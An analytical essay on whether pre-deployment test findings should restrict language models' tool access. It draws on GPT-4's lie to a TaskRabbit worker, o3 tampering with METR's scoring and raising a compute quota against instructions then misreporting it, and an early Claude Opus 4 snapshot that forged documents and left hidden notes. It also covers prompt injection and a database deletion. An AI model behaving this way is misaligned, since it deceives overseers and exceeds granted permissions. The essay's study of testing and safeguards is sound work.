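# Whether concerning behaviour in a pre-deployment test should affect a language model's access to tools

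## What is being decided when a model gets tools

A language model produces text, which changes nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Tool access connects the model to programs that use its output to run code, read or change outside systems, or spend money. People usually call a model that works through a task this way an agent. Before a model gets this access, developers and outside testers run pre-deployment tests for dangerous abilities and for concerning behaviour, meaning conduct that would be harmful or unauthorised in real use, such as deceiving someone or going beyond the task.

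During a pre-deployment test, a model might tell its user that it has repaired a fault and checked the repair when it has done neither. A week later, its developer must decide whether the model may run code on live systems that other people depend on. OpenAI faced an early version of this problem in 2023, after GPT-4 misled a hired worker in a test. Even an undisputed test result does not settle the decision, because the model misbehaved with one set of tools and the developer is deciding whether to give it a different set.

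The stakes of giving a model tools have risen because more of the tools in use can change things outside the model. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them by whether they read data, help a model reason, or change something outside it. Stein estimated that tools of the last kind rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads, and a downloaded tool may go unused, so the trend is better evidence than the exact shares.

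### How a tool call works

A model cannot open a web page or delete a file by itself. The developer of an application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. In an example from *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model responds with a structured request for the weather tool. The application runs the lookup and sends the result back with the original question and the model's request. The model then replies that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

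In longer tasks, the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software carries out every request, so that software can also decline a request, record it, or hold it until a person approves. A developer who distrusts a model can therefore intervene at this point without relying on the model to behave well.

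Either the model's developer or the customer may run a tool. Anthropic runs web search and a code sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its own servers, where several searches may take place before the customer's application receives anything. For shell commands, file edits and control of a desktop or browser, Anthropic publishes the request format and the customer's application carries out the request. Anthropic says most tool traffic goes to tools that customers wrote.

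A developer that sells a model to programmers does not choose most of the model's tools. If it keeps a distrusted model out of its own browser product, a customer can still build another browser product with that model. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar tool that someone had published in December 2024, before Anthropic added its own in April 2025 and OpenAI did in August. Such a developer therefore makes a large part of its decision about tools when it releases a model that can call them at all.

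### Levels of access

What can go wrong depends on what sits at the other end of the request. The table gives a rough order.

| Level of access | What the model's output can do | What a false or unauthorised step can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Inform or persuade a reader | The reader's beliefs, and whatever the reader then does |
| Read-only search | Fetch pages and records | The same, plus any private data that leaks out in a search query |
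| Code in a sandbox without network | Run programs and change files on an isolated machine | The work inside the sandbox, as long as the isolation holds |
| A browser that can submit forms | Order, book, post and register on outside sites | Third parties, and purchases or messages that nobody can call back |
| Credentials to real accounts | Act in the name of a person or company | Money, records and private correspondence |
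| The developer's own infrastructure | Change the developer's code, training runs and monitoring | The safeguards themselves, and later models |

Ranking tool access on a single scale is a simplification. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), a summary by the US standards institute NIST of a workshop of about 140 experts, uses two scales. The first covers whether a tool can only read, write within limits or write freely, and the second covers whether its environment is trusted. A coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely but works with known material, while a research agent on the open web changes nothing but takes in text from anybody.

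Trust in the environment matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to turn a model against its user by hiding instructions in material the model reads. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to meet such instructions on the open web, and that it can only carry them out if it has a tool to act with. A browser that submits forms both exposes the model to these instructions and lets it act on them, so I place it above sandboxed code in the table, although running code may sound like the greater power.

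Workshop participants also asked whether an action can be undone. A wrong sentence in a draft takes a minute to fix, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code.

The levels also overlap. In comments to a NIST centre on the security of agents, Anthropic (2026) described an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nothing malfunctions, and the agent stays within its permissions. Granting calendar access therefore also grants a limited ability to send messages, and a bare list of tools will understate what a model can do with them.

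### Capability, propensity and affordances

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, or when someone pushes it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar definition from the philosophical literature, crediting a system with a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Finding a security flaw in a web server on request is a capability. A propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances without anyone telling it to. For example, if a programmer asks a model to make a failing program pass its tests, the model may tend to rewrite the tests instead, even if it has the skill to repair the program. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises evaluation for concentrating on capabilities and lacking a good formal model of propensities.

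*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure what a model would do separately from what it is able to do. Each model received a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned against the harmful tool and described the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returned an error, and the researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing the harmful tool under pressure, 79.0%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised the score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's function and the warnings did not change.

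A model could finish the task only by breaking the rule, so these scores don't measure how often models would fail in ordinary work. But every model had the same simulated powers, and they still behaved very differently.

What a model writes about a request does not reliably predict what it will do with a tool. *The A-R Behavioral Space* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested four models in a sandbox with tools to write files, read files and run Python, and counted refusals and executions separately. Llama 3.1, responding directly to 30 openly malicious requests, refused all of them but still ran a tool in about one case. When a Mistral model had to reflect on security before responding, it refused 23% of the malicious requests and acted on 43%. DeepSeek's model showed no mismatch between refusals and tool use in any condition. The samples are small, but a tester who reads only the conversation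 would miss these mismatches.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as internet access. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances, while contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it might obtain from its present position. For example, adding two six-digit numbers is a reachable capability for a model that cannot do the sum itself but can browse to a calculator. Giving a model a browser expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute capabilities.

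Terminology varies between papers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions an agent can carry out through its tools, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. A call for stricter controls on more capable systems may therefore refer to systems with more access to tools rather than more intelligent ones.

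If the model that claimed a repair it had not made does this in one task out of a thousand, it will make ten false claims in a day of ten thousand tasks. With text-only access, ten readers receive a wrong answer and some notice. With access to a company's accounts, some of the claims may be about refunds that customers never get. With access to the developer's own infrastructure, one may lead staff to believe that a broken monitor is working. According to Stein, the underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. The example holds the rate fixed for simplicity, but the o4-mini result is a reason to expect that a new set of tools can change the rate too.

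### The possible responses

A developer with a bad result in hand has several options and can combine them.

- Refuse the access. This gives up the work the tool would have done, and it protects only if no other tool leads to the same place.
- Grant a lower level. Stix and colleagues distinguish an affordance from a permission: an agent may be able to reach a social media site and read posts while lacking the authorisation to publish any.
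- Add safeguards, meaning measures outside the model's own dispositions, such as a sandbox, a monitor or a confirmation step.
- Retrain the model and test it again. The second test has to vary the surface of the situation, or the model may simply have learned to avoid tools with alarming names.
- Limit the users. Anthropic first released its Chrome browser agent to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before widening access.
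- Grant the access unchanged, on the ground that the behaviour could do little harm at this level or that the test was too artificial to count.

Retraining is easily confused with a safeguard. OpenAI had trained Operator, its browser agent, to ask for consent before irreversible actions. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which it made a purchase without asking, although the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Asking for consent is a propensity, and it can fail like any other. The model's propensities matter much less if the software that executes its requests blocks a payment until the user clicks to approve it.

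Sharkey and colleagues want decisions about access to depend closely on test results. They recommend auditing every proposed change in a system's affordances, widening access in stages, and having enforceable plans for what follows a concerning evaluation. Without such plans, they write, "there is little purpose in doing these evaluations at all." That goes too far, since even an unplanned response can be a good one. But a company that chooses its response after seeing the result, with a launch date already set, has an obvious incentive to interpret the result favourably.

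Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, put less weight on test results for now. They study loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and argue that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and propensities would lead to it, or at what threshold. They would give every system only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. A developer can apply this rule without judging the model's character. But the rule is not enough when the task itself requires dangerous access, as when an agent that repairs live systems has to be able to change them. The developer then needs some reason to trust the model, and its conduct in tests is one of the few available. The developer can let the task set the upper limit on access and use the test results to help decide how much of that access to grant and with which safeguards.

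One way to record this decision is as a graded verdict. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes four grades: blocked, not ready, ready with caveats, and ready. Certain failures, including breaking the rules on tool use, cap the overall score so that good marks elsewhere cannot offset them. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, and the scoring system carries its name, but the cap is sensible regardless of the product.

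### Tools before release

A model usually goes through training, testing, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) and public release, in that order. These stages overlap, and the model can have access to tools in any of them.

Models first get tools in training. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs in the same request formats for shell commands, file editing, desktops and browsers that its customers later use. Sharkey and colleagues separate offline training, on a fixed body of data, from online training, in which the model's outputs affect an environment and produce new data. They argue that online training in the real world carries risks much like those of deployment. Models get tools again in testing, because testers can observe how a model uses a shell only by giving it one, real or simulated.

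Developers often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and this can place the model in the bottom row of the table from the start. Engineers who use a new model to write and run code may give it access to the company's repositories and computing clusters before the public has any access. Public release then often happens in stages, starting with a few users or functions. A test that finishes the day before a public launch is early enough to protect customers, but it may come weeks after the model first worked on the developer's own systems.

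## GPT-4 and the ChatGPT plugins, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the system card, its report on the model's test results and the reasons for release, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 had lied to a hired worker during a test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that ran the test, published its own account on 17 March, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023). METR is the later name of ARC's evaluation team. On 23 March, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI was adding plugins to ChatGPT so that the model could browse the web, run code and use other companies' services.

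OpenAI introduced the ChatGPT plugins nine days after disclosing that GPT-4 had lied in a test. ARC ran the test before the model's release, so OpenAI had already known the result for longer than that and had time to consider it when deciding about plugins.

### The TaskRabbit test

ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help, which OpenAI called autonomous replication. This meant using a rented server and a little money to earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. To let GPT-4 act, ARC connected it to a simple program that ran its code, returned the results and let it hand tasks to new copies of itself.

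ARC told the model that it was on a cloud server, which commands it could use, and that it had the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. Staff first asked the model for plans and judged whether they could work. Staff then had it attempt single steps from those plans, such as using a cryptocurrency wallet to rent a new server. When the model failed, staff sometimes fixed its mistake to see whether it would then succeed or fail somewhere else.

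Many websites screen out automated visitors with a CAPTCHA, a small visual puzzle. GPT-4 could not solve these, but a service called 2captcha solves them for a fee. Opening a 2captcha account requires solving a CAPTCHA, so the model needed a person to do it. It posted a job on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the transcript from ARC Evals, as the evaluation team was then called, the model offers $20 to anyone who will open the account and send back the login details.

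The model had no direct connection to TaskRabbit. A researcher acted as its web browser and pasted its messages into the chat with the worker, who did not know a machine had written them. ARC said the researcher would have taken over if the model had written something likely to upset or frustrate the worker.

The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing before replying. The model wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and added that it should make up an excuse. It then replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

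### How much of the lie was the model's own

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reduced the episode to five bullet points and left out the researcher at the keyboard. Newspapers and websites had little else to work from. In the week of the release, Cox wrote in Vice (*GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*) that some details were unclear, but still told readers that GPT-4 had hired and deceived a real person to get what it wanted.

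The transcript gives a messier picture. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post by a self-described layperson who worked through the six pages partly with AI assistants, reconstructs the order of events:

- ARC supplied the details of a debit card with $250 on it.
- The worker opened the account and returned the login without asking about robots.
- The model tried to check the login and met two more CAPTCHAs, which it set about solving although it could not.
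- An ARC staff member overrode this and steered it back to the worker. The question about robots came during these extra requests.
- The model paid the worker before it used the last solution. The page had timed out by then, and the login failed.

The blogger argues that a fair researcher would have stopped at the extra CAPTCHAs and started a new run. This is a good objection to any claim that GPT-4 thought up and carried out a scheme by itself. It is a weaker objection to the claim that GPT-4 deceived someone, because nobody at ARC told it to lie or gave it the excuse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective account, accepts that researchers provided the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring a worker, but still attributes the lie to the model.

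However, the prompt gave the model a reason for concealment by describing a goal of gaining power, which an ordinary customer's instructions would not do. The episode is also a single exchange, and OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the system card to illustrate particular risks. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that the incident proved a competence for social manipulation, but one exchange with a worker who asked in jest is too little evidence for that. The test established that GPT-4 would sometimes deceive a stranger without being instructed to, but ARC did not report how often it told the truth when a worker asked the same question.

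A developer could have acted on the lie without knowing how often GPT-4 lies. The lie matters most for tools that send a model's messages to people outside the conversation. OpenAI could have required a user to approve each such message, or had the software label it as machine-written.

### What ARC found, and about which model

ARC's main finding was that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI summarised this as "probably not yet capable" and listed the limits of the evidence. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on these tasks, and it did not have access to the version that OpenAI released. That version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and weakness in these areas had limited the earlier versions.

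OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the same passage. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 while stating in print that it lacked a reliable judgement on this risk. It had run its own adversarial tests on similar versions in the preceding months and on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

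ARC's team returned to the question later in 2023 in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built four agents, three using a version of GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to steal a student's university login with a fake email and website.

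Two of the agents ran on identical software, one with the early GPT-4 from the pre-release tests and the other with the launch version. ARC Evals reported that the launch version completed three more tasks, so ARC's pre-release tests had used a weaker model than the one the public received. The team suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning, meant to make the launch version more helpful and harmless, had also made it a better agent. The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning was the cause, because OpenAI had listed other changes too. The comparison is also small, since 48 runs across four agents and 12 tasks allow only one run per agent on each task.

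The launch version was still a long way from replicating itself. In the login task, the agent based on it researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a hosting company's website. Kinniment and colleagues judged that surviving unaided on the internet would be considerably harder than the tasks their agents failed. ARC had underestimated the released model because it tested an early version, but the error was too small to overturn ARC's conclusion.

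These tests measured what GPT-4 could do and deliberately ignored what it was inclined to do. When GPT-4 or Claude refused a less ethical step, as they often did, the person supervising the run replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one in which the model agreed to make a plan, and let it continue from there. The supervisor did this ten times in the login task, at about 6% of the agent's actions. The method suits an estimate of the worst that someone could get the model to do, because an attacker might also find a way around refusals. But the results are not evidence of how GPT-4 behaves, good or bad, when left alone.

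Kinniment and colleagues also used versions of GPT-4 without plugin support, and thought it plausible that versions with it would make more capable agents. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, ARC had tested GPT-4 with a different set of affordances from the one OpenAI was about to give it. The March finding could have informed a decision about plugins but could not have settled it.

### The objection that the test was reckless

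Some readers of the system card worried more about the experiment than about its result. ARC had told a new model to seek power, given it code to run, and put it in contact with a stranger. One reader asked whether the machines had been isolated from the internet. Others compared the test to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They worried that methods for drawing out dangerous behaviour could leak, or that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

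In reply, a member of ARC accepted that such research needs care, and more care if testers begin to fine-tune models. But they argued that ARC's supervised test was much less likely to start an AI takeover than OpenAI's public release of the same model, and that the training of GPT-5 was more likely still to start one. They thought the greater danger was underestimating what models could do and finding out too late.

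ARC also described its precautions. A researcher oversaw the model's actions and could step in. The fake emails targeted volunteers or ARC's own staff. Where a step would have been illegal or dangerous, staff sometimes told the model that the step had succeeded and watched what it did next. For the later set of 12 tasks, ARC Evals instructed staff to halt a run before the agent interacted with anyone who had not consented. It noted that these guidelines had not applied to the TaskRabbit episode.

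The comparison with public release is persuasive about the chance of a catastrophe in 2023, but it doesn't justify letting the model deceive the worker without the worker's consent. ARC's confidence in its supervision was also somewhat circular. It argued that the agents were too weak to hide harmful actions from the people supervising them, but its evidence came from the evaluation those people were supervising. ARC acknowledged that this could change as models improved, and by 2026 models under test had accessed outside systems that their testers never intended them to reach.

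The developer of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal through repeated steps, told ARC that the system card's description of the test had inspired him. ARC had not intended this, but thought that someone would soon have built such a program anyway, and pointed to LangChain, a similar project that had developed independently. It still withheld material from its later report, including complete transcripts and detailed accounts of where its agents were strong or weak, according to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*.

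### What the plugins granted and withheld

The plugins expanded the public release, which may have been the larger risk. OpenAI's 23 March announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, describes two plugins that the company ran itself, a third that anyone could host, and a first group from 12 outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier.

| Plugin | What it let the model do | What OpenAI withheld |
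|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Search with Bing and read pages | Submitting forms and other transactions |
| Code interpreter | Run Python and work on files the user uploads | Internet access from the code |
| Document retrieval | Search a person's or company's files, with permission | Any effect beyond the search |
| Outside services | Use whatever functions the company offered, such as ordering food | Use of a plugin that the user had not switched on |

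OpenAI limited the browser to GET requests, which fetch pages. Buying something or posting a comment usually needs another type of request, which sends the website information to act on. OpenAI said the limit reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. For the code interpreter, it ran the model's Python code in a sandbox behind a firewall and capped each session's resources. It acknowledged that blocking internet access made the code less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff."

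OpenAI also limited the plugins at first to a small number of developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers from a waitlist, and planned to widen access as it learned more. The Decoder reported that the company said it was going slowly because of new security risks.

In tests of the plugins, OpenAI's staff and outside collaborators found that, without safeguards, the plugins could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse information that users sent them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to design restrictions and to inform its decision to release the plugins gradually.

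OpenAI made no such statement about ARC's result. The announcement does not mention ARC, although ARC may have been among the outside collaborators, whom OpenAI did not name. In the announcement, OpenAI cited the GPT-4 system card only on overreliance, users' tendency to trust a model too much. The problems OpenAI listed concern what attackers and badly made plugins could do, and do not include autonomous replication. OpenAI did mention "misaligned actions" by the model as a general risk, which could include lying to a stranger.

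Some of the limits would still have obstructed ARC's agent. An agent cannot post a job on TaskRabbit through a browser that cannot submit forms, or set up a server from a sandbox without network access. OpenAI may have chosen these limits with ARC's work in mind, or it may have been following ordinary security practice. The public record supports the claim that tests of the tools influenced their rollout, but it contains no sign that the model's deception did.

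Another test in the system card came closer to what the plugins would do. A tester connected an early GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a literature search, a synthesis planner and a check on whether a supplier sold a compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the tester used the combination to find alternative compounds that were for sale, and ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI noted that someone could repeat the process to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. It concluded that developers should test powerful systems together with the tools and organisations around them.

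The outside services were the weak point in OpenAI's restrictions. Zapier links other applications together, so a user who connected an email account through it could let ChatGPT act on that account, even though ChatGPT's own browser could not fill in a form. Companies also wrote a description of each plugin for ChatGPT to read, and could use it to influence the model's behaviour. Iqbal's *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins* later listed attacks that plugins, users and the platform could carry out against one another, and examined the plugins in OpenAI's store as of 6 June 2023 for the potential to carry them out.

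### Whether developers already had this access

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running commentary on AI, took the launch as evidence of how much OpenAI really valued safety. In his reading, the testers had looked for the wrong kind of problem but still found plenty, and OpenAI had patched what it could. He granted that the limits on browsing and code were real, but only if the user did not get around them with another plugin. He also reported that people had found more than 80 unreleased plugins by altering a request to OpenAI's servers, and that only checks on the user's own computer stopped people from using them.

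He then conceded that OpenAI already sold access to GPT-4 through an API, which lets programmers call the model from their own software. A programmer could put GPT-4 in a loop, run the code it wrote, and feed back the results. This weakens much of the criticism, because if GPT-4 was dangerous with tools, it was dangerous before the plugins existed. ARC's test supports his point, since its staff had turned GPT-4 into an agent with a fairly simple program. Auto-GPT was a similar program available to the public.

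Mowshowitz saw four ways the plugins could still add risk. They gave tools to people who could not program, and made those people more inclined to trust the results. They made it easier and more rewarding for companies to build connections to the model, so more companies would. They could teach everyone bad habits, such as giving a chatbot access to private accounts. Finally, OpenAI could train the model to use plugins well, which outsiders could not do for other users.

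Mowshowitz had at first assumed that OpenAI only described the plugins to the model in its instructions. He changed his mind when the maker of the Wolfram plugin, which does mathematics, wrote that OpenAI had taught ChatGPT when to use it. This training made the plugins substantially stronger than anything a programmer could improvise. He expected the practical effect to be huge, but he still doubted that the plugins changed what was fundamentally possible, and noted that people were already connecting them to rival models.

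The argument from the API is sound, but it only moves the decision to an earlier date, so OpenAI should have weighed ARC's result before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March. The evidence was also weakest then, because ARC had not tested the launch version.

The API argument also depends on treating access as all or nothing, when some tools were better protected than others. OpenAI ran its own two plugins, so it could enforce the limits in the table for every user, which it could not do for tools that API customers ran. A subscriber who switched from a home-made agent to ChatGPT's browser was probably safer. The outside services offered much less of this protection, and they let people who would never have written a program to connect real accounts do so easily. The case for holding back was therefore stronger for Zapier than for the code interpreter.

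One commenter on Mowshowitz's post saw some benefit in an early launch. If companies were going to build such models anyway, it was better for the flawed ones to fail in public while the stakes were low, so that people would learn how hard they are to control. Another commenter criticised people worried about advanced AI for complaining that OpenAI had connected its model to the internet, when hardly anyone had asked it not to. They had argued for years that no sandbox could hold a sufficiently intelligent system, the commenter said, but few of them had campaigned for companies to use one anyway.

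People used the plugins less than either side expected. By June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that plugins had not yet found their market (Willison, 2023). Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not made a habit of using any outside company's plugin. OpenAI has since retired the plugins. Their low uptake limited the harm they could do, so their record is weak evidence of whether OpenAI judged the risk correctly.

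## o3 and Claude Opus 4, 2025: outside warnings and tools at launch

OpenAI connected tools to GPT-4 only after releasing it, but it released o3, a reasoning model, with tools on 16 April 2025. It had trained o3 to decide for itself when to use them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May for coding work in which the model runs commands on its own for long periods. Outside testers had reported misconduct in both models before release. METR had caught o3 cheating on METR's tasks, and Apollo Research had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Opus 4. Neither developer visibly cut back its model's tools in response, although Anthropic retrained Opus 4.

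### How o3 cheated on METR's tasks

METR had 15 days for its evaluation, according to the summary in OpenAI's o3 system card. It gave earlier versions of the model tasks in software and AI research, and a program scored the results. o3 succeeded half of the time on tasks about an hour and a half long, which was better than other public models and better than METR had projected.

METR also detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts, meaning that the model tried to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. One task was to write faster code for a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timing functions to record an implausibly short run. METR counted successful cheating as failure, so a hack could not raise o3's measured ability. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's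 riskiest AI* gives slightly different figures, with three weeks of testing and cheating in 1–2% of cases.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) followed seven weeks after the launch, with fuller results. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one of these tasks it cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider doing so. Harder tasks, or differences in the software connecting o3 to its tools, could also explain the gap. The figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

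When a developer decides which tools to give a model, the conditions behind these rates matter more than the average. Programmers often keep a project's automatic tests next to its code, so an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too. Giving a model like o3 this access recreates the conditions in which o3 cheated most.

On one RE-Bench task, METR tried several added instructions and ran o3 20 times with each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the work as research with real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR expected the model to find that story contrived. When METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times, so it did not always misunderstand what users wanted.

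METR still called the cheating it had observed "relatively benign", because o3 described its tricks openly and a user could usually tell quickly when its code did not work. METR worried more that developers would fix the problem carelessly. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR thought it safer to close the loophole in the scoring program. This concern makes it harder to rely on retraining a model and testing it again, because a model that passes the second test may have stopped cheating or may be cheating in ways that are harder to detect.

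### What the testers could not rule out

METR could not rule out that o3 was sandbagging, or hiding what it could do. According to OpenAI's summary, METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging might not have shown up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require testers to analyse the model's internal reasoning.

METR and OpenAI tried a limited version of this for reward hacking. METR wrote a classifier, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then returned the 15 most suspicious records and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged records contained reasoning about reward hacking. An outsider can apparently check a model's reasoning without having all the records, which developers are reluctant to share. But a search for cheating is weak evidence of whether a model is concealing its abilities.

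Apollo Research tested o3 for deception and found that it schemed less than o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. Two of Apollo's simulations are directly about permissions. In one, an agent was given 100 credits of computing time for an urgent job that needed more, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and later told a system administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In the other, o3 would get administrator rights only if it promised not to use a particular tool. It promised and then used the tool.

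Apollo thought that o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but that smaller harms were possible without proper monitoring. A developer could have prevented both violations without relying on the model to obey, by denying it permission to edit the quota and disconnecting the forbidden tool.

### The tools o3 had on the first day

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans got access to o3 on 16 April. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its launch announcement that its reasoning models could for the first time "use and combine every tool within ChatGPT". They could search the web, run Python on uploaded files, work with images and generate new ones. OpenAI's (2025) system card, published the same day, also listed canvas, automations, file search and memory.

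Programmers could connect o3 to their own tools through the API, although some had to verify their organisations first. OpenAI also introduced Codex CLI, a coding agent that works on the user's computer and uses models such as o3.

OpenAI justified the release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It had determined that o3 and the smaller o4-mini "remain below the Framework's 'High' threshold in all three categories." The categories were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model's honesty does not count towards any of these, so o3 could have cheated far more often and still passed on the same grounds.

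The new safeguards in the announcement mostly concerned what users might ask for. OpenAI had rebuilt its safety training data to include more refusals on biological threats and malware, and a monitor flagged about 99% of the biological-risk conversations that its testers staged. These safeguards would not stop o3 from rigging a test of its own code. METR found similar results with the released model, which suggests that any retraining between versions had not removed the behaviour. OpenAI's visible response to the misconduct was to disclose it, writing that everyday users should know about the gap between the models' statements and actions.

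This decision was defensible for ChatGPT. Neither METR nor Apollo is on record asking OpenAI to withhold a tool, and most of the tools there let o3 read, calculate and produce files. The worst likely result was faulty work with a false account of it, which a user might have received even without the Python tool. The decision is harder to defend for Codex CLI, because the files there belong to the user, who may deploy broken code after seeing it pass a rigged test. OpenAI could have cited protections specific to Codex CLI, but the reason it gave for release did not distinguish between tools.

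OpenAI's outside testing later became broader. OpenAI said that outside assessments of GPT-5 covered scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight. In a November progress report, METR (2025) called its own risk assessment of that model "a big step forward".

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 was much stronger. Anthropic had hired Apollo to examine an early snapshot, a version saved during training, and published the findings in its *System Card* (2025). Apollo looked for in-context scheming, in which a model deceives the people in charge to pursue a goal from its instructions. Apollo's prompts encouraged that kind of reasoning.

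The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It was also more proactive and sometimes doubled down when asked follow-up questions. Apollo found it trying to write self-propagating worms, forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for later instances of itself, although these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* illustrates the new behaviour with excerpts from two transcripts. One contains the forged documents and what Apollo called small self-restoring scripts, a more modest description than "worms".

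Apollo judged the snapshot not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming, and worse at sabotaging other AI systems than two earlier Claude models. But it objected to how often the model deceived when deception was useful, and wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." Apollo was recommending that a developer refuse all access because of the model's propensity to deceive, even though the capability tests were fairly reassuring.

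This recommendation is stricter than the principle of least privilege, which Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo, would apply to every system. The two are compatible if a high enough rate of deception means a developer cannot trust a model with even minimal access. But Apollo did not publish such a rate in its advice, so other developers could not use it as a threshold.

### The repair, and who checked it

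Anthropic agreed with much of Apollo's assessment. Its staff had observed similar behaviour in the snapshot, and it described the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, as "highly concerning". It attributed Apollo's results largely, but not entirely, to the model obeying the system prompt too readily. A system prompt is the standing instructions a customer's application gives a model. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none resembled the usual prompt for a helpful assistant. In Anthropic's own tests, early snapshots would help plan terrorist attacks or search simulated dark-web markets for weapons-grade nuclear material if the prompt gave them a suitable role.

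While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data containing harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes to the training because it did not think the omission was the only cause. In one test, Anthropic asked the model to run deceptive applications, such as a medical advice app that sells sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, but the final model's compliance rate fell to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

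Anthropic therefore has a good answer to the charge that it ignored Apollo, because it did not release the model that Apollo tested. It found a specific fault, repaired it and measured an improvement. Developers test models before release to find such faults while they can still fix them, and holding the snapshot's behaviour against its successor forever would give them little reason to look. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for delayed or missing safety reports on their latest models, while Anthropic published its report, including Apollo's advice, at launch.

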